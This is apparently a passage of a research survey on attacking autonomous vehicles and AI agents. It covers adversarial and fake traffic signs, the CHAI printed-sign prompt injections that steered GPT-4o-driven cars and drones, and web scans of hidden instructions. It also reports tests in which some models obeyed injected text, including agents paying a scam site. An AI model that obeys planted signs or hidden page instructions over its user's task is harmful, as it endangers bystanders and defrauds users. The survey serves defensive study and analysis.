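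Memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment during the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. To fake a sign, the attacker needs only one false detection. Suppose there are m moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each of them independently with probability p. Then:

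**Probability of hiding = pᵐ**

**Probability of faking = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ**

With ten moments, the results are as follows.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |

A laboratory study that averaged over all camera frames would score both attacks in the 90% row at 90%, but on a car with sign memory, the hiding attack would fail about two times in three.

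The gap looks this wide because the calculation assumes the moments are independent. But the lighting and the printed pattern stay the same throughout an approach, so success at one moment makes success at the next more likely. If each attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, both would work 90% of the time. Real attacks fall between these two cases. However strongly the moments are linked, hiding can't succeed more often than it does at its least favourable moment, and faking can't succeed less often than it does at its most favourable one.

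Measurements on research detectors suggest that attacks often work very poorly at their least favourable moment. When Wang and colleagues tested RP2 on the model it was made for, it hid the stop sign in 57% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with memory would probably detect the sign on that last stretch, and the researchers estimate an overall success rate of 6.6% when they account for this. When transferred to six other research detectors, the three methods succeeded in an average of 39% of frames but an estimated 12.6% of approaches, which is not far from what the researchers saw on the cars.

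Memory doesn't fully explain the car results, however. The one car that showed no memory of signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks succeeded against did remember signs. Something else must protect the first car, perhaps a network that differs more from the research detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor.

Their tests also took place at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof of the car park they used. By their formula, a slower car has more chances to detect a sign. Over 30 metres, if storing a detection takes one second, a car has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign on about 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 80% at 30 mph. The low success rate on the roof may therefore understate the danger at ordinary speeds, at least for the cars with memory.

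### Fake signs on commercial cars

If sign memory helps fake signs, fake-sign attacks should work much better on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the tests of the four cars. The team used an image generator to make posters that most people would see as a logo or street art but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the poster showed a real sign.

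A fake stop sign made using one research detector fooled six others outdoors in an average of about 90% of video frames, ranging from 64% to 100%. Older methods transferred far less well. In a digital comparison, a fake sign made with SIB fooled its own detector 99% of the time but seven others only 0.5% to 20% of the time. The new posters were less effective in the dark, when the fake stop sign succeeded in 48% of frames.

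Ma and colleagues then drove two cars from leading brands past their posters, ten times for each scenario. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of runs. The fake signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, for one of the cars, a warning about children crossing. The team cleared the cars' memory between runs so that a success in one run couldn't carry over into the next.

The gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, because the two studies also differ in the goal of the attack, the method, the type of sign and probably the cars. Ma and colleagues also didn't show that the cars would act on the fake signs. An observer in the back seat watched the display, and nobody measured braking. In a simulator, a car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs but never for fakes made with older methods, which it recognised too late. Timing can therefore matter even when one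 detection is enough to put a sign on the display.

This is the best evidence so far that one method can work across manufacturers, but two cars are a small sample. Ma and colleagues also don't make clear whether any single poster fooled both cars. A method that works on many cars is a serious weakness even if each car needs a new poster, but a mass effect on mixed traffic would require one poster that works on all of the cars.

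### Transfer between other driving systems

Most cars today treat recognizing signs and detecting lane lines as separate tasks, but many newer research systems use a single network to plan a path from camera images. Attacks on these systems sometimes transfer very well and sometimes only weakly, and shared components seem to explain part of the difference.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) used two variants of one driving model to represent a car whose software was updated after the attacker obtained a copy. The variants processed images with the same type of network but differed in later layers. An adversarial patch made for one variant worked about as well on the other as one made with knowledge of the other's exact settings. An update may therefore leave a vulnerability in place even when it changes much of the software.

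Transfer was also high in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which compared three models that combine images with text. Counting a patch's effect on its own model as 1, its effect on the others averaged 0.82 in a scene with a pedestrian crossing and 0.83 on a highway. Two of the models share a widely used type of image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, and the highest rate, 0.92, was between those two. The third has a different encoder and was somewhat less affected. (These patches work by distorting what the model perceives; signs with readable commands are another way to mislead such models.)

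Other experiments found much less transfer between models. All three attack techniques compared in *UniAda* (2026) transferred weakly from one driving model to another. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that patches made for one detector usually work poorly on others, and they designed a patch specifically to transfer. On a model not used in its design, the patch reduced the detection score to 32 out of 100, compared with 57 for a plain grey patch and 37 for the best older method they tested. The model could still detect many objects.

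None of these four studies tested a car on sale. Laboratory transfer rates may not predict how often a method fools commercial cars, since one with a 90% rate in the laboratory fooled none of the four commercial cars. But commercial cars could also be easier to fool than laboratory rates suggest, as one car was easier to fool than the research models.

### One model of car and all cars

The danger is well established for a single model of car. Keen's stickers misled a Tesla, and Wang and colleagues found stickers that hid a stop sign from one popular model on every run. One altered sign could therefore affect every passing car of that model that runs the same software. The effect on traffic depends on how many of those cars there are. If 1,000 cars pass a junction in a day and 50 are the vulnerable model, stickers that work only on that model would hide the stop sign from those 50, though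 a driver in any of them could still see it.

No published test comes close to showing that one alteration can mislead all cars. Current evidence suggests that hiding a sign from a mixture of models is unlikely to work and that faking one is a more realistic threat, though researchers have tested fake signs on very few vehicles. Both conclusions could change as manufacturers replace their software, particularly if more of them adopt the same image encoders.

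A robotaxi fleet is closer to the single-model case, and its cars have no driver to notice the mistake, but none of these experiments involved a commercial robotaxi. Some driverless cars can also check what they detect against a stored map. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such a check in the manuals and websites of the brands they tested. Those sources mention only cameras for reading signs.

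None of these studies documents a malicious use of altered markings or signs against cars on public roads. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it knew of no customer whom the team's techniques had ever affected. That statement doesn't cover other manufacturers or later years. It's also unclear how often anyone would recognise such an attack. If stickers on a stop sign caused a crash and someone later removed them, the crash might look like an ordinary software failure or driver error.

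## Written signs that robots read as commands

A conventional sign detector reports only the types of sign it was trained to recognize, such as stop signs and speed limits, so a board with the word "Proceed" on it has no effect on a car that relies on the detector. A vision-language model, which has no fixed list of signs, can also read a diversion notice, a shop front or a piece of cardboard, and any of them may affect its decisions.

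DriveLM, a research driving system, is a simple example. It takes six camera images, three facing forwards and three backwards, and asks a vision-language model a series of questions about them, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian. It uses the answers to work out what the car should do. One part of the model converts the images into the same numerical form as the words of the questions. A language model then processes the images and questions together and writes an answer, such as "stop", which other software turns into steering and braking.

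The words on a sign therefore reach the language model along with the developers' questions, and nothing reliably separates the two, as with the CV in David C's example. This makes a planted sign a physical form of indirect prompt injection.

### The CHAI experiments

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably a printed sign could take control of such systems. Their attacker can put a poster or a screen where the vehicle's camera will see it, but can't touch the vehicle or interfere with the camera feed. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, and can send the model trial images beforehand and read its answers. Sending trial images is easy with a model that anyone can use online, but would be much harder with a carmaker's private model that runs only inside its cars.

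The researchers set up three tasks:

- In aerial tracking, a police drone searches for a missing patrol car, and the attacker labels a civilian car so that the drone follows it instead.
- In driving, a car waits while pedestrians cross in front of it, and the attacker's sign has to make it move.
- In emergency landing, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.

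The tracking and landing images came from simulators. For the driving images, the researchers digitally added the sign to photographs of real streets. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, on the images used to design it | Sign, on new images |
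|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for aerial tracking, but its detailed results give 92.0% and 92.5%. Its headline figures for driving and landing, 81.8% and 72.8%, are for GPT-4o. InternVL's rates exaggerate the sign's effect, because that model often made the dangerous choice with no sign present.

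Burbano and colleagues also report "average transferability above 70%". They use "transferability" to mean that a sign designed on one set of images still works on new images shown to the same model. All three GPT-4o rates are above 70%, but InternVL's range from 51% to 67%, and the average over both models is 69%. Success on new images matters for a fleet because its cars would pass a sign at different distances and in different light. But the researchers did not report whether a sign made for GPT-4o would work on InternVL, or the reverse, so their results don't show whether one sign could mislead vehicles from different makers.

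The physical test used a small robotic car with another robot stopped in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers fixed a printed sign either to the robot in front or beside the route, and photographed the scene from the car's position in varied conditions. GPT-4o told the car to go forward in 87.8% of trials with the sign on the other robot, 92.5% with the sign beside the route, and 4.3% with no sign. InternVL's rates were 54%, 42% and 17%. The paper's claim of at least 87% on a real vehicle therefore holds only for GPT-4o.

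One of GPT-4o's written explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. A vehicle with a separate collision check might not have carried out the command.

Holding up a sign did not always work. DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, correctly kept the car stopped for pedestrians when the attacker's sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed". But "Proceed" did work on a sign that looked slightly different. A maker who tested a few plain signs and saw them fail would therefore have learned little about how the model would respond to others.

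Readable text also worked much better than a conventional adversarial patch. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of trials, and one covering 64% succeeded in only 40%. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA.

The same threat applies to indoor robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers notices on counters, labels on appliances and signs on walls. The researchers passed the text directly to the language model instead of photographing it, so they call their success rates an upper bound.

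### Telling a genuine sign from a planted one

Making robots ignore all writing is a risky defence, because a car might then drive past a "Road Closed" sign. A robot has to heed some signs and ignore others, a problem that *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls trust boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates trusted input, such as the user's commands, from data that arrives from outside. On a road, one camera image can contain both a warning that should override the passenger's request and an instruction that somebody planted, and the robot can't tell from the image who put either of them there.

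Driverless cars already miss some genuine closures. In June, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off freeways because they had entered construction zones. Cones and barriers usually mark such zones too, so the problem may not have been a failure to read signs.

Chang and colleagues paired users' requests with two kinds of writing in the image. Helpful writing gives a good reason to depart from the request, such as a notice that the microwave is out of use. Misleading writing diverts the model to something the user doesn't want, such as throwing away a credit card that the user wanted on a shelf. The main tests used 250 picture-editing cases and 100 household robot tasks, with the text in plain white letters in a corner of the image. The researchers counted a success when the model's plan moved closer to the instruction in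 the image than to the user's request.

The seven models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. Most detected the text in more than 80% of images, but they often left it out of their plans. GPT-5 followed helpful text in only 3.7% of cases and misleading text in none, so it resisted planted instructions by ignoring nearly all text. GPT-4o did better, following 65% of the helpful texts and 8% of the misleading ones.

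These rates for misleading text are far below CHAI's. Burbano and colleagues designed their signs against a particular model and asked it an open question, such as which roof to land on. Chang's tests used plain text that had to compete with an explicit request from the user. More elaborate wording raised GPT-4o's average for misleading text in picture editing from 7.8% to 28.7%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that most models are more susceptible to misleading text than to helpful text, but by their averages, six of the seven models are more susceptible to helpful text. The conclusion may depend mainly on the household robot tasks, which they found the most vulnerable.

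The differences between models affect how many robots one sign could influence. Every model received the same kind of plain text but responded very differently, so being able to read a sign is not enough to make a robot obey it. Invisible changes to the pixels carried over between models even less. Made with full access to one model, Qwen, these changes succeeded against it in up to 94% of misleading cases, but in at most 14% against InternVL and about 1% against GPT-4o.

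#### A remedy in three steps

Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all the writing and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, following the writing if it is helpful and the user's request if the writing is misleading. The table shows how often each model followed the text before and after this change, as a share of cases.

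| Model | Misleading, before | Misleading, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

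The models improved most at following helpful text, which most of them had largely ignored. In tests on GPT-4o, a simpler filter that removed any writing that looked like an instruction or warning stopped all the misleading text, but also all the helpful text. Adding only the first step, which draws a model's attention to writing without judging it, raised the rate at which Gemini followed misleading text from 5.5% to 36%.

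The evidence on driving is much thinner and consists of examples based on edited street photographs. An unprotected model, told to drive forward, ignored a "Road Closed" sign. In another scene, it turned right because of a roadside advertisement. With the three-step method, it stopped for the closure and ignored the advertisement.

This method judges a sign by its text and whether that text fits the scene. It should therefore catch an instruction to drive into pedestrians, but it would probably accept a planted "Road Closed" sign, as most human drivers would, because the sign can look exactly like a genuine one. To reject it, a car would need evidence from outside the image, such as a record of which roads are closed.

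The checks are also less independent than they look, because the same model performs all three steps. A weakness in that model could affect both the step that reads the sign and the step that judges it, although Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to deceive both. They acknowledge that official-sounding wording may sway the model. Three calls in sequence also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car. They suggest training smaller models to do the first two steps.

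Burbano and colleagues consider another remedy, accepting instructions only from people whose identity the robot can verify. They think this could work in a household but not on a public street, where a car may have to obey a construction worker it has never encountered. They conclude that the robot has to decide whether an instruction suits the robot's surroundings and task, which is close to what Chang's second step is meant to do.

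### Vision-language models in commercial vehicles

Waymo's driverless cars use a vision-language model differently from DriveLM. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, alongside a faster component that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). Both feed into the part of the system that plans the car's path. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. The cars themselves run smaller models with the same structure.

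Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the model's contributions "hints" and explains that such models are too slow for real-time control. The car also has a detailed map, and a separate layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A diagram in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, includes "text tokens" among the data in the system but does not show how much they affect the car's path.

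In the CHAI driving task, Waymo's checking layer would probably stop the car from accelerating into the pedestrians. It might not stop a car from obeying a false closure notice, because a car can turn around or wait without breaking a law or risking a collision. If a sign fooled one Waymo car this way, it could fool many others on the same street, and enough stopped cars would block traffic much as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

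Chinese carmakers have put such models in far more vehicles. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports the mass production of MACH VLA, a single vision-language-action (VLA) model that handles perception, reasoning and driving. In September the company began sending a new version to the cars of nearly one million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Li Auto describes the system as assisted driving, so there is a driver at the wheel who should be able to overrule a bad decision.

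A system called VLA does not necessarily write out its plan in words. XPENG (2026), another Chinese carmaker, announced that its VLA 2.0 turns images into driving decisions without first translating the scene into language. This removes the written commands that CHAI exploited. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that the model still integrates linguistic data, so the car may still be able to respond to words. VLA 2.0 is also a supervised system, but XPENG planned to begin robotaxi trials with it in 2026 and named Volkswagen as its first customer.

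Tesla's published notes are less informative. The company is developing a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In late 2025 it added route planning to its vision network so that cars could respond to blocked roads and detours, according to release notes reprinted in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025). Later notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, list extending "reasoning" beyond the end of a trip as a future improvement. Neither set of notes explains whether the car acts on the wording of an unfamiliar sign.

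None of these documents describes a commercial driverless fleet that a vision-language model steers by written commands alone, as in the CHAI tests. CHAI's success rates therefore can't be applied to today's robotaxis. They are more relevant to drones, since some commercial drone controllers already let users connect the kind of off-the-shelf models that Burbano and colleagues tested.

But the number of vehicles that share one model is growing. Tesla now uses the same model for its driver assistance, its robotaxis and the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe on Nvidia's Alpamayo software, with data collection due to start in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). If that software obeyed a planted sign, every car in the fleet could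 have the same weakness until an update fixed it.

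## Hidden instructions on the open web

Instructions on the web can reach machines without people noticing, whereas a planted road sign has to be in view of a camera, so people nearby can usually see it too. When a browser or an agent requests a page, the server sends back much more text than a browser displays. The response begins with *headers*, short technical notes about it. The page's source code follows, and can contain programmers' comments, descriptions of images, and *metadata*, such as labels that help search engines classify the page. Styling can also make ordinary text invisible on the screen.

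Whether a hidden instruction reaches an agent's language model depends on the tool that fetches the page. Some tools pass on the whole response, while others remove the code and keep only the text. An instruction in a header has no effect on an agent whose tool discards headers. But text that styling hides from people often remains, and the model receives it in the same form as the visible text.

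In 2026, several security teams published the results of searching the public web for hidden instructions. They found thousands. Most were apparently meant to amuse, annoy or repel, and far fewer were designed to steal anything.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, collected from earlier research and expanded with variations in wording. They added 3,346 matching responses from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet servers directly and can find some that no other page links to.

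A matching phrase proves little, because security tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore decided whether each text was meant to instruct a machine or only discussed such instructions. They grouped similar matches, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups, and gave closely similar cases the same label. They then opened representative pages in a browser and checked the remaining matches one by one. The team cross-checked 200 of each reviewer's decisions for consistency.

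| Source | Matches | Confirmed instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All, without duplicate hosts | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl figures can show how common these instructions are, since the team took responses from the other two services because they already contained a suspicious phrase. The rate is:

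**9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million**

The rate for hosts is about 11 per million. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that dividing all 2,042 hosts by the number of hosts in Common Crawl would exaggerate that rate sevenfold.

The count has errors in both directions. The reviewers accepted every match in a header without inspecting it, reasoning that such phrases rarely appear there by accident. That is plausible, but it means that nobody individually checked 51% of all the confirmed instructions, including at least 45% of those from Common Crawl. The search also misses disguised instructions and many that aren't in English, because it looks for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

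The wording is highly repetitive. The team sorted the instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. Searching for known phrases probably exaggerates this repetition, because it misses unusual wording.

The number of pages can also be a poor guide to how many people are involved. One template appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts.

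About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the response that browsers never display, and styling hid another 18%. Only 236 of the 15,387 (1.5%) were plainly visible when the team opened the pages in January 2026. The remaining instructions had disappeared by then or were on pages that wouldn't load.

#### How long they last and which sites have them

Older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive suggest that the instructions last a long time. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an instruction three months earlier and 66% had one a year earlier. But this method leaves out pages whose owners had removed their instructions before October 2025. About a third of the instructions in the displayable part of pages had also gone by January 2026, for example because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

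The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked from 100,000 to 1,000,000. That should limit how many agents encounter them, although agents may not favor the same sites people do. Job boards, shops and web hosting companies were exceptions, with high rates even among some very popular sites.

### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes.

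| Purpose | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the machine's work | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive instructions are requests for useless output, such as nonsense or endless repetition. A much smaller group of 157 contains commands that could do damage if an agent ran them, such as by deleting a database. The promotional ones are requests for models to recommend a product, cite a page as an authority or write only positive reviews, and 48 of them are meant to help a job candidate pass automated screening. To detect bots, site owners usually ask any machine that reads a form to include a particular word in its answer, so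 that they can recognise the reply as automated.

In the Common Crawl sample, 81% of the instructions were in material the site operator controlled, 18% were in contributions such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. These labels are based on where the text appeared, which doesn't always show who wrote it. An intruder or a plugin supplier could also have put text in the operator's part of the page.

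#### Whether protective instructions are attacks

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive text and 1,795 had protective text, so at least 1,617 had both. A single instruction can be both disruptive and protective if it demands meaningless output and then forbids anyone to train a model on the page. Much of the disruptive text, the largest "offensive" category, therefore probably comes from site owners trying to drive scrapers away.

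Website owners have some reason to try using hidden instructions to turn away automated visitors. The standard method is robots.txt, a file that lists which visitors may read which pages, but obeying it is voluntary. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) cites evidence that some scrapers follow only some of the file's directives.

Protective instructions work the same way as malicious ones, since both are meant to replace the task that the agent's user set. Text intended to stop a company from scraping a whole site can also stop an assistant from reading one page aloud to a blind user.

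A reasonable test of whether a hidden instruction is defensive is what the user loses if the agent obeys. If the agent declines to summarise a page, the user loses only that page's content, which the owner could have withheld anyway. Other deterrents do more harm. Google's own scan, published in April 2026, found a site that tries to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. An instruction to delete files is more harmful still, and it isn't defensive even if the site's owner is angry about scraping.

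Academic researchers also use hidden text, in their case to catch AI agents posing as human survey respondents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested survey items containing a request for any machine reading them to reveal its instructions. The researchers made the text unselectable so a person couldn't interact with it by accident. If part of these instructions appeared in an answer, they knew an agent had written it.

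Security teams do something similar when they plant instructions for attackers' AI agents in *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract intruders. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. That training protects ordinary users, but it also makes these defences less effective. Attackers' agents can also learn to spot the decoys. With a list of clues, one such agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the list.

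### Why other scans give different numbers

Google also used Common Crawl, which releases two to three billion pages each month. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found many harmless pranks, some requests for AI summaries to include useful context, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep agents away. They found few attempts to steal data and described them as unsophisticated.

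The scan's most widely repeated figure is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If there were only a few dozen cases, much of the rise could be due to changes in which pages the archive collected.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study by the security company Signals Corps, examined only the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 release. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps also scanned 113,457 sites' llms.txt files, which owners write for language models, and found injection attempts in two.

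Andrews's count of thirty sites can't be compared directly with the 5,408 header instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on operators' own pages in Common Crawl. A server can attach the same header to every page it sends, so a few sites can produce thousands of instances. Andrews also searched a smaller sample, from nearly a year later.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on hidden instructions found in the company's monitoring data. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6% of cases, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Potentially damaging commands make up only 1% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The public archive they used contains different pages from the company's monitoring data, and the two teams defined their categories differently.

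The two studies differ even more on visibility. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the instructions were visible text, compared with 1.5% in the larger study. Andrews observed that Unit 42's list of delivery methods omits headers, which explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because even among the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in the displayable part of pages, only about 5% were visible.

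| Source | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, plus matches from two server scanners | 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Common Crawl releases from November 2025 to February 2026 | Malicious category up 32%; no totals |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | Shares by aim and method, with 13 cases described |
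| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, September 2026 | Injection attempts from 30 sites |

The teams also disagree about how serious the same kind of text is. Unit 42 ranks an instruction by the harm it would do if an agent obeyed, so a hidden command to delete a database is "critical" even on a personal website. Google also classes such commands as destructive, but thinks that simple ones are unlikely to succeed and that most are experiments or pranks. Both judgements are defensible. Unit 42's ranking is more useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, while Google's assessment gives a better idea of what the people who write these pages intend.

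None of these scans covers the whole web. Common Crawl skips most large social networks and pages that require a login. It may also miss hostile pages that a site shows only to AI agents, the tactic that *A Whole New World* (2025) describes. Some servers already distinguish agents from people. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that targeted only a particular company's agent could send Common Crawl's crawler a clean page.

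### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They chose 100 different instructions at random, took a page containing each, and asked 13 models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the hidden instruction instead of summarising the page.

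| Format | What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer | Followed, excluding failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain text | Words without code | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | Source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | Headers and source code | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Small models, with up to about eight billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of them.

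The researchers attribute this to clues in the source code that someone has hidden the text, such as its styling or its position in a comment. A model can use these clues to recognise that the text isn't part of the page's normal content. Converting the page to plain text removes them, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

They warn against concluding that source code is safe, because it is much longer than plain text and many trials failed when the page was too long for the model to take in at once. The last column of the table excludes those trials, and plain text still has by far the highest rate. This correction is only approximate, because the small models were the most likely to follow the hidden instructions and also the most likely to fail on long pages.

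Plain text also has the advantage that converting a page to it normally discards headers and comments, so a model that reads only plain text never receives the instructions in them. If the 100 instructions included some of these, the 3.9% understates how often models obeyed the instructions they received. The best choice for someone building an agent may be to discard the headers and comments but keep the information about what is visible on the page, as the snapshots mostly do.

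The two closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials, and the small models did so in only 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it.

Whether a model follows hidden instructions can depend as much on the user's request as on the instructions' format. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool with instructions placed in headers. The models found the headers but did not act on them by default. When the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs.

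At these rates, roughly 800 of 100 million pages drawn at random from Common Crawl would contain an instruction. Agents reading all the pages as plain text would follow roughly 31 of those instructions (3.9%), most of which would only produce nonsense. But agents don't choose pages at random, and a criminal can try to put a page where they will find it.

### Attempts and confirmed harm

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that are the clearest examples of criminals doing this. In one, the attackers built a site disguised as documentation for a software library and raised its search ranking. They used hidden text and metadata to tell agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The page offered the same purchase to human programmers, so the attack didn't depend on agents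 alone.

In a closed environment with no real money, Zscaler gave its own test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on the site with 26 different models. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to persuade models that the fake site was the official one. No model believed this when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake one legitimate when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate when it was the only source.

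Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them. The sites were real, but the agent and its payments were part of a test. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that this money may have come from earlier attacks.

The claim grew stronger as it spread. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, reported that the two campaigns had caused financial losses and classed the harm as "realized". An AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's account mentions no such losses. A measure of actual damage based on the number of entries in incident databases could therefore include a laboratory test as a theft.

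Other reports of serious attempts also stop short of showing that an agent obeyed:

- Unit 42 found a page advertising fake military glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an advertisement checker in use. It also found pages that tried to make agents buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to the attacker.
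- In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten sets of instructions on live sites, with aims that included financial fraud and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One contained complete details for a PayPal transaction, but trackr.live found no evidence in Forcepoint's report that any payment had gone through.

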